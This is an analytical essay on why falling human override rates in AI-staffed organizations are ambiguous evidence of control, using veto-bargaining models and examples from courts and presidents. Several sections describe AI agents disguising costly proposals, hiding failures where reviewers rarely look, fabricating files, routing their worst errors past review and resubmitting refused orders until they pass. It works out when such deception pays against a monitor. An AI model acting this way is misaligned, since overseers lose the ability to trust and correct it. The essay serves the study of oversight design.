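# Falling human veto and override rates in AI-staffed organizations: what they show about control

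## What an override rate measures and why a fall is ambiguous

An override rate is the share of AI decisions sent for human review that the reviewer rejects or changes. An organization that hands work to AI systems and has people approve the results can measure this rate with little extra effort. Suppose the rate was 8% last year and is 2% now. The AI may be making fewer mistakes, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. It is also possible that the cases that deserve a veto no longer reach the reviewers, or that the AI has adapted its proposals to what they will accept. The drop is consistent with all of these explanations, which have very different implications for human control.

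Organizations in which AI does most of the work and people keep a veto are still few and small. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, runs shops and cafés close to this model. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive over other agents, which handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Andon Labs says there are zero human "decision-makers", although the company itself employs the staff at its San Francisco shop and guarantees their pay. In Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated, a draft bill titled *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) would create a legal form for companies with an AI agent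 as manager and exactly one owner, called the "member". *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported in November that nobody had yet introduced the bill.

The owner of such a company would have good reason to watch how often people use the veto. Under the Delaware draft, the AI manager must document every action in a signed record, which could produce far more records than one person can read. The owner is also liable for allowing business outside the company's stated purpose if they knew or should have known about it. A monthly count of refusals and changes is an easy way to summarize all those records. Company directors are in much the same position, as is a minister whose department uses AI to decide benefit claims, because they answer for decisions they will never see.

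*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organizations check rejection and correction rates, the reasons for rejections and how long reviews take. It warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), similarly says that adding a person to an automated process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

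No published study has tracked the override rate in an organization run mainly by AI. The evidence comes from human institutions with veto powers, decision tools in places such as courts and hospitals, and coding agents (AI systems that write and run software). Each only partly resembles an AI-run organization.

### What counts as an override

The proposer, here usually an AI system, drafts the decision. The reviewer is the person who can accept, amend or reject it. An override is either a veto, which rejects the proposal and puts nothing in its place, or an amendment, which is a change the reviewer makes or demands before accepting. For example, if the AI proposes to order 400 chairs, the manager can veto the order or amend it to 250.

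An override rate doesn't capture other kinds of intervention well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system. A manager who switches off the purchasing agent for a week intervenes once but may stop hundreds of orders. A developer who retrains the agent changes every later order without overriding any. Under the paper's framework, the test of oversight is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, and there is no target number of interventions.

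An override rate also depends on what an organization chooses to log. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the EU AI Act's oversight duties into questions for companies that use AI in hiring, including how they log and trace overrides and reversals. A dismissal at Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, shows why this can be hard to answer. A worker there had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the AI manager, Luna, had written the attendance policy, forgotten it, and needed a reminder to look it up. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* adds that Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. Human staff then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

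A log of formal refusals would contain no overrides in this case, because the AI recommended a dismissal and people approved it. If the warning counts as a proposal and the guidance as a demand for a change, there was one amendment. Either way, people strongly influenced the outcome, mostly before the step that an override rate records.

The choice of denominator can be just as misleading. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two arrangements that people often lump together. In one, the person is a "gate", and nothing happens until they approve. In the other, the person is a "switch", and the AI's decision takes effect unless they step in, perhaps within a fixed veto window. With a gate, someone has at least clicked on every decision counted. With a switch, when nobody steps in, someone may have read the decision carefully and agreed, or nobody may have opened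 it. Suppose 1,000 decisions pass through a veto window, and the reviewer opens 200 and stops 10. The override rate is 5% of the decisions reviewed, or 1% of all decisions. If the company starts reporting the second figure instead of the first, its override rate will appear to fall from 5% to 1% even though nothing else has changed.

An override rate also depends on how much each review covers. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission to run a single command or for approval of a whole plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports rejection rates of 3% for permission requests and 39% for plans. Most of the commands are probably routine, while a plan combines many choices, any of which might lead a reviewer to reject it. An organization's override rate could therefore jump when its reviewers move from single actions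 to plans, even if neither the AI nor the reviewers' standards changed.

Rules about what needs approval also shift the rate mechanically. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users can write rules that always allow certain kinds of command. Each such rule removes near-certain approvals from the count, which raises the override rate, while adding requests for trivial actions lowers it.

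Override rates leave out some human influence. Baum and Laux describe people who set limits before the system runs, and others who read the logs afterwards and adjust the system for next time. If the owner writes a $500 spending limit into the AI's instructions and the AI keeps to it, there will be no $2,000 purchases to veto. The override rate falls because the owner's control has moved to an earlier stage.

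### The arithmetic

Suppose now that the organization has fixed all of this: it counts the same kind of decision in the same way every month, and counts only decisions that a person reviewed. Three quantities then determine the override rate R:

- e, the AI error rate among reviewed cases, meaning the share of them that are wrong by a standard independent of both the AI and the reviewer;
- h, the hit rate, meaning the share of the wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides;
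- f, the false override rate, meaning the share of the correct decisions that the reviewer overrides.

The override rate is the sum of the justified and the unjustified overrides:

**R = e·h + (1 − e)·f**

The distinction between h and f comes from signal detection theory, which studies how observers tell a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs, and Gaube and colleagues build on the same idea. The reviewer gathers cues that something is wrong and steps in once the evidence seems strong enough. If the reviewer starts to demand stronger evidence, h and f fall together. If the reviewer cannot see the relevant cues, h falls towards f, and when the two are equal, overrides are unrelated to errors.

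An owner most wants to know how many wrong decisions get through. Among reviewed cases, that share is e·(1 − h), which does not appear in the formula for R. The organization observes only R, which depends on three unknowns.

A hypothetical organization starts with e = 10%, h = 70% and f = 1%. Its reviewers see every decision, override 7.9% of them and miss errors in another 3%. The table compares this starting point with three organizations whose override rates have fallen to about 2%.

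| | Start | A: the AI improves | B: reviewers stop checking | C: errors bypass review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate among reviewed cases (e) | 10% | 1.5% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Hit rate (h) | 70% | 70% | 15% | 70% |
| False override rate (f) | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Override rate (R) | 7.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Uncaught errors, share of all decisions | 3% | 0.45% | 8.5% | 9.5% |

In Organization A, the AI makes far fewer mistakes, reviewers are as alert as ever, and uncaught errors have fallen to less than a sixth of their old level. In Organization B, the AI makes as many mistakes as before, but reviewers have stopped looking for them, and uncaught errors have nearly tripled.

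Organization C has introduced triage, a step that decides which cases a person reviews. Cases above some level of risk or uncertainty, the escalation threshold, go to people, and the rest go through without review. As at the start, 1,000 of 10,000 decisions are wrong. People review 5,000 decisions, but these contain only 75 of the errors, perhaps because the AI does the sorting and is confident in its worst mistakes. The reviewers catch 52 or 53 of the 75, and nobody reviews the other 925 errors. In total, about 9.5% of all decisions are uncaught errors, which is the worst outcome of the three even though the reviewers are doing their job well.

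The columns for A and C show identical error rates, hit rates and false override rates among reviewed cases, so nobody could distinguish these two organizations even with a perfect study of the reviewers' work. Someone would have to look at the decisions that skipped review. In B, by contrast, anyone who tested the reviewers would quickly find their hit rate of 15%.

Real organizations will rarely be such pure cases. Suppose the AI error rate halves to 5%, while the hit rate falls to 30% and the false override rate to 0.5%. The override rate is again about 2%, but uncaught errors rise from 3% of decisions to 3.5%. Managers could truthfully say that their AI had become twice as reliable, even though more errors were getting through.

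A high override rate is not reassuring either. If the AI errs in only 1% of decisions (e = 1%) and the reviewer overrides 7% of its correct decisions out of habit or dislike, the override rate would be almost 8%, about where the example began, and nearly all of those overrides would be mistakes.

Organization A has a milder version of this problem. Out of 10,000 decisions, its reviewers now make about 105 justified overrides and 98 unjustified ones. If each justified override corrects an error and each unjustified one introduces an error, review lowers the final error rate only from 1.5% to a little over 1.4%. If all errors count equally, that gain barely justifies keeping the reviewers. The case for keeping them would have to be that the errors they catch are more serious than the ones they introduce. That may well be true for large payments or dismissals, but it is less likely for chair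 orders.

The override rate R sets an upper limit on the share of decisions in which reviewers catch an error, because every caught error counts as an override. If people override 2% of the decisions they review, they correct at most 2 errors per 100 decisions. If the owner knows that the AI gets 10% of those decisions wrong, then the reviewers catch at most a fifth of the errors. But finding the AI's error rate requires an audit or something like it, which has its own difficulties.

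### Why reviewers stop catching errors

Two mechanisms could turn the starting organization into B, and people often confuse them. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), crediting Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), describes it as substituting the recommendation for vigilant reasoning. It doesn't require fatigue or boredom, so it can affect the first case of the morning. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe related habits, such as treating fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and agreeing more readily with an AI's answer when it comes before one's own. A possible remedy for the last habit is to have reviewers write down their decision before they see the AI's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites work by Buçinca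 and colleagues in which this reduced overreliance, though people preferred and trusted the designs that did not require it. A better AI may also make the bias worse, because reviewers who rarely see errors have little reason to look for them and little practice in finding them. A fall in e can therefore lead to a fall in h.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many similar requests. It results more from the number and sameness of the requests than from any belief about the AI. Anthropic uses the term for what happens to Claude Code users who must confirm one command after another. In a test it commissioned, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. (Anthropic published the result to support replacing most of those prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the comparison.) Fatigue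 ought to ease after a break or with fewer requests, whereas a reviewer who trusts the AI too much will probably still do so after a break, so it is worth recording when overrides happen. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether disagreement declines over time or as the AI's work grows more complex, which they read as "growing acquiescence rather than improving agent quality". They also suggest tracking how long people spend on each review. Neither sign is conclusive, since experienced reviewers get faster too, and an improving AI will give them less to disagree with.

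### When the proposer adapts to the reviewer

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI's proposals do not depend on who reviews them. In practice, an AI that learns what the reviewer rejects, whether through training, stored notes or explicit instructions, can change what it proposes. Political scientists use the term "anticipated reactions" for cases where a proposer adjusts in advance to what a veto holder will accept.

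The AI may adapt by complying. For example, if the owner keeps refusing leases longer than two years, the AI stops proposing them. If long leases were a mistake, the AI's error rate has fallen and the organization looks like A. The veto still shapes what the AI proposes, even though the owner no longer uses it. Bargaining models formalize this possibility.

An override rate can fall because the AI has learned to comply with a reviewer's mistakes. Suppose a manager rejects every unfamiliar supplier, including good ones. The rejections of good suppliers are false overrides. An AI that learns to propose only familiar suppliers will lower the override rate by withholding sound proposals, which then never appear in the log. The manager is firmly in control, but purchasing has not improved.

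The AI may also learn to make its proposals look acceptable. They are wrong as often as before, but their summaries are smoother, or the doubtful part sits where the reviewer seldom looks. Then h falls, as in B, but the reviewer is working as hard as ever, so a rest break or a lighter workload will not restore it.

Mitchell and colleagues explain how this could happen without anyone intending it. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human feedback, including whether users approve. A tired reviewer approves quickly and accepts a rationale that reads well. If the developer treats that approval as evidence of success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely. Mitchell and colleagues also cite tests in which agents hid their failures by giving unsupported results, replacing sources they could not reach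 with others, or fabricating files. An agent that can predict what a reviewer will skip could put its failures there. Mitchell and colleagues infer the full feedback loop from known incentives and describe it as potential.

Compliance and concealment can look the same to a reviewer, because in both cases objectionable proposals stop appearing and there is less to refuse. To tell them apart, someone whose approval the AI has not learned to win must judge the proposals.

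## Bargaining models: how a strong veto can go unused

Political scientists faced this problem long before organizations used AI. In the 1930s Carl Friedrich wrote that influence is hard to see because most of it works without any visible change of course. When asked how much public opinion affected foreign policy, Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, could name only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the office to change its policy. But his colleagues discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to their next move, and by guessing correctly they avoided having to back down.

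Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions holds that if someone has forced a reversal even once, their influence probably affects many other decisions in the same setting. An owner who overrides 2% of an AI's decisions can therefore use the rule to claim wider influence, but one who has never overridden any cannot. The influence may also do harm. Before the First World War, Lord Grey, the foreign secretary, feared that the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that Britain would fight Germany alongside France and Russia. The Foreign Office hesitated, and some people later counted that hesitation among the major causes of the war.

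### The take-it-or-leave-it model

Friedrich offered no way to calculate how much an unused veto achieves. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) provides a model that can. One of its main examples is the local school budget. Officials propose a figure, and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a fallback level that the law fixes in advance. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) applies the same model to American presidents, who can sign or veto a bill but cannot rewrite it.

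The simplest bargaining model puts every possible decision on a line. Each side prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal, and the proposer knows the reviewer's ideal. Suppose an AI system proposes a shop's monthly advertising budget. The AI "wants" to spend $10,000, which need only mean that it would spend that much if nobody could refuse. The owner thinks $4,000 is right. If the owner refuses the proposal, spending stays at the current $2,000.

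The owner will accept any budget from $2,000 to $6,000. A budget of $6,000 is $2,000 too high, which is as bad for the owner as the $2,000 fallback, and the model assumes that a reviewer accepts in a tie. The AI therefore proposes $6,000. It never proposes more, because the owner would refuse and leave it with only $2,000.

With an owner who approves everything, the AI proposes $10,000, and again there is no veto. Both logs have a veto rate of zero, although only the first owner's veto power reduces spending, by $4,000. Cameron and McCarty conclude that it is "impossible to infer anything about the extent of veto power" from how often vetoes occur.

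At $6,000, even the first owner is no better off than if they had refused, so the whole benefit of the deal goes to the proposer. The veto limits how bad the outcome can be for the owner, but it doesn't make the AI propose what the owner wants.

The fallback determines how tight that limit is. If spending would stay at $3,000 after a refusal, the owner accepts at most $5,000. If a refusal means no advertising at all, the owner accepts up to $8,000. Romer and Rosenthal prove the general rule that the worse the fallback is for the voters, the more the proposer can get. They also derive the odd result that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some taxes without a vote. That money keeps the schools open even if voters refuse a budget, so officials can't use the threat of closure to push through a large one.

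This probably matters more for AI-staffed organizations than anything else in the model. An organization that hands its purchasing to an AI may later let its human buyers go. Before, if the owner refused the AI's order, a person could do the job instead. Now refusing means having no stock. The owner's veto becomes less useful every year, while the veto rate stays at zero.

A veto alone also helps an owner much more against an AI that does too much than against one that does too little. Suppose the AI wants to spend $3,000, the owner wants $8,000, and the fallback is still $2,000. If the AI proposes $3,000, the owner will accept, even though that is far too low for them, because a veto would cut spending to $2,000. Cameron and McCarty cite work by Kiewiet and McCubbins on US government spending, which found that the veto gave presidents strong power when they wanted to cut budgets but much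 less when they wanted to raise them.

*Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (Miller 2017) compares this kind of veto with the power to amend. An owner who can amend sets the figure at $4,000, whatever the AI proposes. The AI gets $4,000 whether it proposes $4,000 or $10,000, so it has no reason to prefer either proposal. The shop would spend the same amount whether the amendment rate was 0% or 100%. The override rate may therefore be an even weaker measure of control when reviewers can amend freely than when they can only refuse.

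Miller also considers a proposer that doesn't look ahead and always asks for its own ideal. With the original numbers, it proposes $10,000, the owner refuses, and spending stays at $2,000, even though both sides would prefer $5,000. If the AI then learns to look ahead, its proposals drop to $6,000 and the veto rate falls from 100% to zero. The owner gains nothing except having fewer refusals to issue, because $6,000 is as far from the owner's ideal of $4,000 as $2,000 was.

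### When the proposer is unsure of the reviewer

A proposer with perfect knowledge never triggers a veto, so the basic model can't explain the vetoes that do happen. Cameron and McCarty explain them by making the proposer uncertain. Suppose the AI now proposes advertising budgets for a chain of franchised shops, each with its own owner. Most owners resemble the first one, but a share s are stricter: they want $3,000 and accept only $2,000 to $4,000. The AI knows how many owners are strict but not which ones.

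The AI has two sensible options. If it proposes $4,000, everyone accepts, and the result is $6,000 short of the AI's ideal. If it proposes $6,000, the shortfall is $4,000 when the owner accepts and $8,000 when a strict owner refuses. The average shortfall from proposing $6,000 is $4,000 plus s times $4,000, so this option is better when s is below one half. In Cameron and McCarty's general formula, the threshold is the gap between the two reviewers' ideals divided by the gap between the milder reviewer's ideal and the fallback, here (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

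While the share of strict owners, s, is below one half, the AI proposes $6,000 to everyone and the strict owners veto it, so the veto rate equals s. Once s passes one half, the AI proposes $4,000 to everyone and no one vetoes. So if s rises from 40% to 60%, the veto rate falls from 40% to zero because the owners have become harder to please. The milder owners, who used to get $6,000, now get the $4,000 they want.

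Other changes can also bring the rate down from 40%:

| Change from the starting point | Veto rate | Average spending per shop |
|---|---|---|
| None (40% of owners are strict, and the AI wants $10,000) | 40% | $4,400 |
| The share of strict owners rises to 60% | 0% | $4,000 |
| The share of strict owners falls to 10% | 10% | $5,600 |
| The AI learns which owners are strict | 0% | $5,200 |
| The AI comes to want only $5,000 | 0% | $4,000 |
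| All owners approve everything | 0% | $10,000 |

When the AI learns which owners are strict, it proposes $4,000 to them and $6,000 to the others. The refusals disappear, but no owner is better off. When the AI's aim moves to $5,000, it has less to gain from the gamble and gives it up once more than a third of the owners are strict. This is an example of Cameron and McCarty's general prediction that vetoes become rarer as the two sides' ideals move closer together.

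The rate drops suddenly from 40% to zero because the model has only two kinds of owner. With many degrees of strictness, it would probably change more gradually. But the ambiguity would remain. The second and last rows of the table have the same veto rate, yet the shops in one row spend two and a half times as much as those in the other.

### Threats, reputations and staged vetoes

So far the owners have said nothing before the AI makes its proposal, but real veto holders talk a great deal. Cameron reports in *The Presidential Veto* that presidents facing a hostile Congress threaten vetoes very often, and that the threats seem to win concessions. When a president stays silent, Congress can take it as a sign of consent.

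Talk of this kind can replace vetoes altogether, as in a model by Matthews that Cameron and McCarty present. Suppose 20% of the owners are lenient and want $9,000, 35% want $4,000, and 45% are strict and want $3,000. If nobody comments in advance, the AI does best by proposing $6,000, and the strict owners refuse. If the owners speak first, the lenient ones say they like the AI's plan and get $10,000, while all the others threaten to refuse. Strict owners make up more than half of those making threats (45 of 80), so the AI proposes $4,000 to that whole group and everyone accepts. The veto rate falls from 45% to zero, and the owners who wanted $4,000 get it.

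The threats don't have to be entirely honest. The owners who want $4,000 would have accepted $6,000, but they do better by sounding like the strict owners. Cameron and McCarty show that even a reviewer who would accept the proposer's ideal may threaten to refuse. So the AI can't learn each owner's true limit just by asking. In an AI-staffed organization, a message such as "keep it under $4,000" is the equivalent of a threat.

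Reviewers can also use vetoes to build a reputation. If the AI can make a second proposal after a refusal, an owner who wants $4,000 has a reason to refuse $6,000. They lose nothing by refusing, and the AI may conclude that they are strict and propose $4,000 next. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto. It works only while there is more bargaining to come, so they predict that vetoes of important bills will become less likely at the end of a legislative session. Similarly, a manager who refuses many proposals in January and few in December may have grown tired of checking, or may have already shown the AI where the limit is.

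Some proposers want a veto. In what Cameron and McCarty call the blame game, Congress passes a popular bill that it knows the president will reject, so that voters see the president as extreme. Gilmour, in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, tested how common this is. Gilmour read news stories from the days when Congress passed bills that presidents later vetoed, covering six Congresses in which the president faced a hostile majority. If a veto was a miscalculation, reporters should have been unsure what the president would do. In fact, leaving minor bills aside, 30 vetoes looked certain when the bill passed and the president had threatened another 17, while only 13 were in real doubt. Gilmour judged that 28 of the certain and threatened vetoes fit the blame game. (These were Gilmour's own classifications, although the paper lists the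 bills so that readers can check them.)

Although an AI purchasing agent has no voters to impress, its organization may have to convince a regulator or an insurer that its reviewers are active. The organization could arrange for the agent to submit a few obviously bad proposals each month, which the reviewers would refuse. The veto rate would then depend on what the organization wanted the regulator or insurer to see.

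### Telling full control from none

Scholars of American government disagreed over the same puzzle in the early 1980s. Many believed that regulatory agencies had escaped congressional control, because Congress rarely held oversight hearings, gave agency budgets and appointments only brief attention, and often knew little about what agencies did. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran replied that we should expect to see all of this if Congress were firmly in control. Committees can reward agencies through their budgets and influence who gets appointed, while congressional staff monitor agencies informally. Hearings are then a "club behind the door" for agencies that get out of hand, and the more effective that threat is, the less often Congress needs to hold them.

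Two theories are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observations. Rare hearings fit both full control and none, so Weingast and Moran looked for a prediction on which the two theories differ. They studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. If Congress controls the FTC, the kinds of cases it brings should follow the views of the Senate subcommittee that oversees it. They measured those views with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gives each senator. The scores alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC issues. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer lending law, and a smaller share under an older law that protects small businesses, when the subcommittee's scores were higher.

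Weingast and Moran also explained the one time Congress did use its sanctions. In 1979 senators publicly attacked the FTC, and over the next two years Congress stopped several of its investigations. Most observers thought Congress had at last caught a runaway agency. Weingast and Moran noticed that nearly the whole subcommittee had changed after the 1976 election. Its average score fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the FTC still had many cases under way that the old members had encouraged. On this reading, the burst of sanctions came because the reviewers had changed and the proposer had not yet adapted.

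In a 1985 article on the National Labor Relations Board, the political scientist Terry Moe criticized models of this kind, which include only Congress and the bureaucracy, and argued that many forces influence an agency. Wikisum's *Moe* summarizes the article in notes by graduate students. His objection is a serious problem for the FTC evidence. Public enthusiasm for consumer protection could have moved the senators and the commission at the same time, in which case the FTC might have brought the same cases without any subcommittee. Weingast and Moran themselves say that one agency can't settle the question. Feinstein also finds, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, that hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies through an implicit threat of sanctions. Hearings would change little if agencies already anticipated everything that Congress wanted.

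An AI-staffed organization can't prove its case by counting vetoes, just as neither side of the dispute could by counting sanctions. The FTC study suggests checking whether proposals change when the reviewer's wishes do. If the shop owner's ideal falls from $4,000 to $3,000 and the AI knows this, its proposals should fall from $6,000 to $4,000. If they are $10,000 both before and after the change, the veto was having no effect. Moe's objection applies here too, because a new version of the AI might arrive in the same month that the owner's wishes change. The owner could deal with this by changing the limit at randomly chosen shops and keeping it the same at the others.

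A second option is to compare proposals made with and without a veto. Cameron regards the lack of such a comparison as the main obstacle to measuring the overall effect of the presidential veto, since every president has had veto power. The comparison can be easier to make with an AI. An organization can give the same system the same cases twice, telling it once that a reviewer can veto its decisions and once that they will take effect directly, without carrying out the second set. The difference between the two sets of proposals shows the veto's effect, provided the AI believes what it is told both times.

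Another relevant measure in Cameron and McCarty's model is what they call the roll rate, which is how often something passes that the veto holder opposes. An organization could estimate this by asking its reviewers to reread slowly a sample of what they approved. The first shop owner would still approve the $6,000, but an owner who had clicked "approve" on $10,000 without reading it might well reject it the second time.

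### Whether the models apply to AI

These models describe legislatures, presidents and voters, so applying them to AI is an inference. They give a reason to read a low veto rate as a sign of strong control only if the AI knows what the reviewer will accept, expects to be worse off if the reviewer refuses, and can't hide what it is proposing.

An AI that has learned nothing about the reviewer, from training on human approval or otherwise, behaves like Miller's short-sighted proposer, and the veto rate will be high. Outdated knowledge is more awkward, because vetoes may not reveal it. When an owner becomes stricter, proposals that used to pass start to fail and everyone notices, as happened to the FTC in 1979. But when an owner becomes more generous, the old proposals keep passing. Suppose the shop owner now wants to spend $7,000, but the AI still proposes $6,000. The owner accepts because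 $6,000 is much better than the fallback, and the AI gets no sign that it should propose more. Its old estimate of the limit could persist for years with a veto rate of zero.

In the model, a refusal always hurts the proposer, because the budget stays at $2,000 and there is no second try. An AI agent can often try again at once. Suppose a tired reviewer wrongly approves a bad order one time in five, and the AI resubmits each refused order until it passes. On average, an order takes five attempts, four of which the reviewer refuses, so the override rate is 80%. Yet if each review is independent, an order has an 89% chance of passing within ten attempts, and nearly all of them pass eventually. Barring refused orders from returning for a month would restore some of the veto's force. So would counting each refusal against the AI's score, though that risks losing some good proposals too.

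The model also assumes that the reviewer sees exactly what is on offer. But the AI might be able to present a $10,000 budget as a $6,000 one, perhaps by booking part of the cost elsewhere. If the reviewer never notices, spending is $10,000 and the veto rate is zero, just as with the owner who approves everything. If the reviewer notices with probability d and then refuses, the AI's average shortfall from its ideal is d times $8,000. An honest $6,000 proposal always leaves a shortfall of $4,000, so the AI does better with disguise whenever the reviewer catches fewer than half of the disguised proposals. A penalty on top of the refusal lowers that threshold. If the penalty were as bad for the AI as a further $32,000 shortfall, honesty would be better once the reviewer caught more than one in ten.

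This is the condition most likely to fail for current AI agents, given the tests mentioned earlier in which agents hid their failures. It also adds another ambiguity to a falling veto rate. The rate falls from 40% to 10% if detection drops by the same amount, and average spending then rises from $6,800 to $9,200. But the rate also falls, to zero, if detection improves from 40% to 60%, because the AI no longer gains from disguise and proposes an honest $6,000. Someone has to check what the shop actually spent to find out which has happened.

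## Records of presidents, courts and boards that seldom refuse

Bargaining models explain why a reviewer may rarely need to refuse, but measuring a particular reviewer's influence requires records. Most institutions with veto powers count refusals, and a few also record what the reviewer asked for or changed before the final decision.

### Presidential vetoes

American presidents vetoed 434 bills between 1945 and 1992, only about 2% of the bills Congress passed, according to Cameron. But the rate was as high as 20% for very important bills under divided government, when the president's opponents control at least part of Congress. Under unified government, presidents rarely vetoed bills, major or minor, according to *Cameron*, adambrown.info's notes on Cameron's book.

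The overall rate is so low partly because it counts large and tiny decisions equally. In June 1947 Harry Truman vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, which rewrote American labor law, and a week later he vetoed a bill for the benefit of one boy's guardian. Most of Truman's 250 vetoes blocked private bills like the second, and most of Grover Cleveland's 304 first-term vetoes blocked benefits for individual veterans who didn't qualify. Cameron found the 20% rate only after using press coverage to sort all the bills, signed and vetoed, by importance.

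An organization that reports a single override rate for all its AI's decisions has the same problem. Suppose reviewers override 1% of routine orders and 20% of major ones. With 900 routine orders and 100 major ones, the overall rate is 2.9%. If the AI then places 4,900 routine orders and the same number of major ones, the rate falls to 1.4%, although the reviewers treat every order as they did before. The rate can also stay the same when reviewers change their behavior. If the reviewers of the original 1,000 orders stopped overriding major ones and began overriding 3.2% of routine ones, the overall rate would still be 2.9%.

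The rate should also be broken down by how much the two sides' interests conflict. Since 1950, leaving out private bills and minor end-of-session vetoes, presidents have averaged about 3.5 vetoes per two-year Congress under unified government and more than 12 under divided government. In an AI-staffed organization, the closest equivalent to divided government may be proposals about the AI's own budget, permissions or monitoring. A veto rate of zero on those proposals would be more worrying than the same rate on routine purchases.

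The bargaining models predict more vetoes when the president's and Congress's preferences are further apart, but Cameron found that measures of ideological distance explain the number of vetoes very poorly. The opposition's share of House seats explains it much better. Under divided government, a Congress in which the opposition holds 50% of House seats draws about 7.5 vetoes, and each further percentage point adds roughly one. There had been only 32 postwar Congresses to study, and Cameron has no settled explanation for the pattern, but suggests that it matters which issues Congress chooses to take up. The number of vetoes may therefore change because the proposer works on different issues, even if neither side's preferences have moved.

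Congress tried to reverse about half of the regular vetoes in Cameron's data and succeeded in about 45% of those attempts, so it reversed roughly one regular veto in five. If senior managers can reinstate an order that a reviewer has refused, counting logged refusals will overstate the reviewer's power.

### One court, two approval rates

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the US government may wiretap or search people it suspects of working for foreign powers. It normally hears only the government's side. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table compiled by the privacy group EPIC, lists no rejections among the more than 15,000 applications the court received between 1979 and 2002. The court cut back two of them in 2002, but the government appealed and won.

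By 2013 the press was often citing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's approval rate of over 99%. In his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, wrote that 24.4% of the matters submitted from July through September had been substantively changed because of the court's questions or actions. By the official count, the court modified only 34 of 1,588 applications in all of 2013, or about 2%.

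The official figure was so low because it covered only final applications. In an earlier letter, Walton described what happens before that stage. The government sends the court a near-final draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The lawyer then tells the government whether the judge is ready to approve the draft or wants more facts or a condition, such as a shorter period of surveillance. The government can add information, change its request, ask for a hearing, submit the application unchanged or drop the matter. By the time it files a final application, it usually knows what the judge will do.

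The 24.4% figure has its own weaknesses. The court was counting the results of its own conversations, most of them informal. Walton acknowledged that it can be "a judgment call" whether a change is substantial and whether the court alone caused it. The court had just started counting, while critics were accusing it of approving everything, so its staff had a reason to classify borderline changes as substantial. The figure also counts an extra fact in an application the same as a cut in the surveillance itself.

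Later statistics suggest that Walton's number was about right. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes a count that includes changes to drafts, as well as drafts the government abandoned after learning that the court would not approve them. The office has written definitions of what counts as a modification, but the underlying numbers still come from the court. The Department of Justice (2026) reported both counts for 2025. The court modified 8 of the 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, or 3%, and refused none. In the count that includes drafts, the court modified 82 of 257 applications for surveillance or searches, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. That is an override rate of 39%, about twelve times as high.

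An organization could produce the same gap without trying to mislead anyone. If its purchasing agent checks with a manager by chat before filing a formal request, almost every formal request will pass. The organization has to keep the first drafts to see what the manager changed.

Walton also pointed out in a footnote that judges refused only 5 of 13,593 applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012, an approval rate of 99.96%. Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, took this as evidence in *The Data on FISA Warrants* (2013) that the surveillance court is tougher than ordinary courts. But EPIC's table shows that the surveillance court fully or partially refused only 3 of about 8,400 applications in the same five years, which is almost exactly the same rate. Its approval rate is slightly lower only if applications that the government withdrew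 are counted as not approved.

Comparing the 24.4% with the 99.96% is also unfair. According to Walton, judges in ordinary wiretap cases see drafts too, so their approval rate leaves out the same kind of negotiation. Brenner asked how many ordinary warrant applications judges modify before granting them but had no figure, so we can't tell which court changes more applications.

### Errors the court could not see

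A court that changes a quarter of the applications it receives clearly has some effect. But the Justice Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, later found many errors the court had missed.

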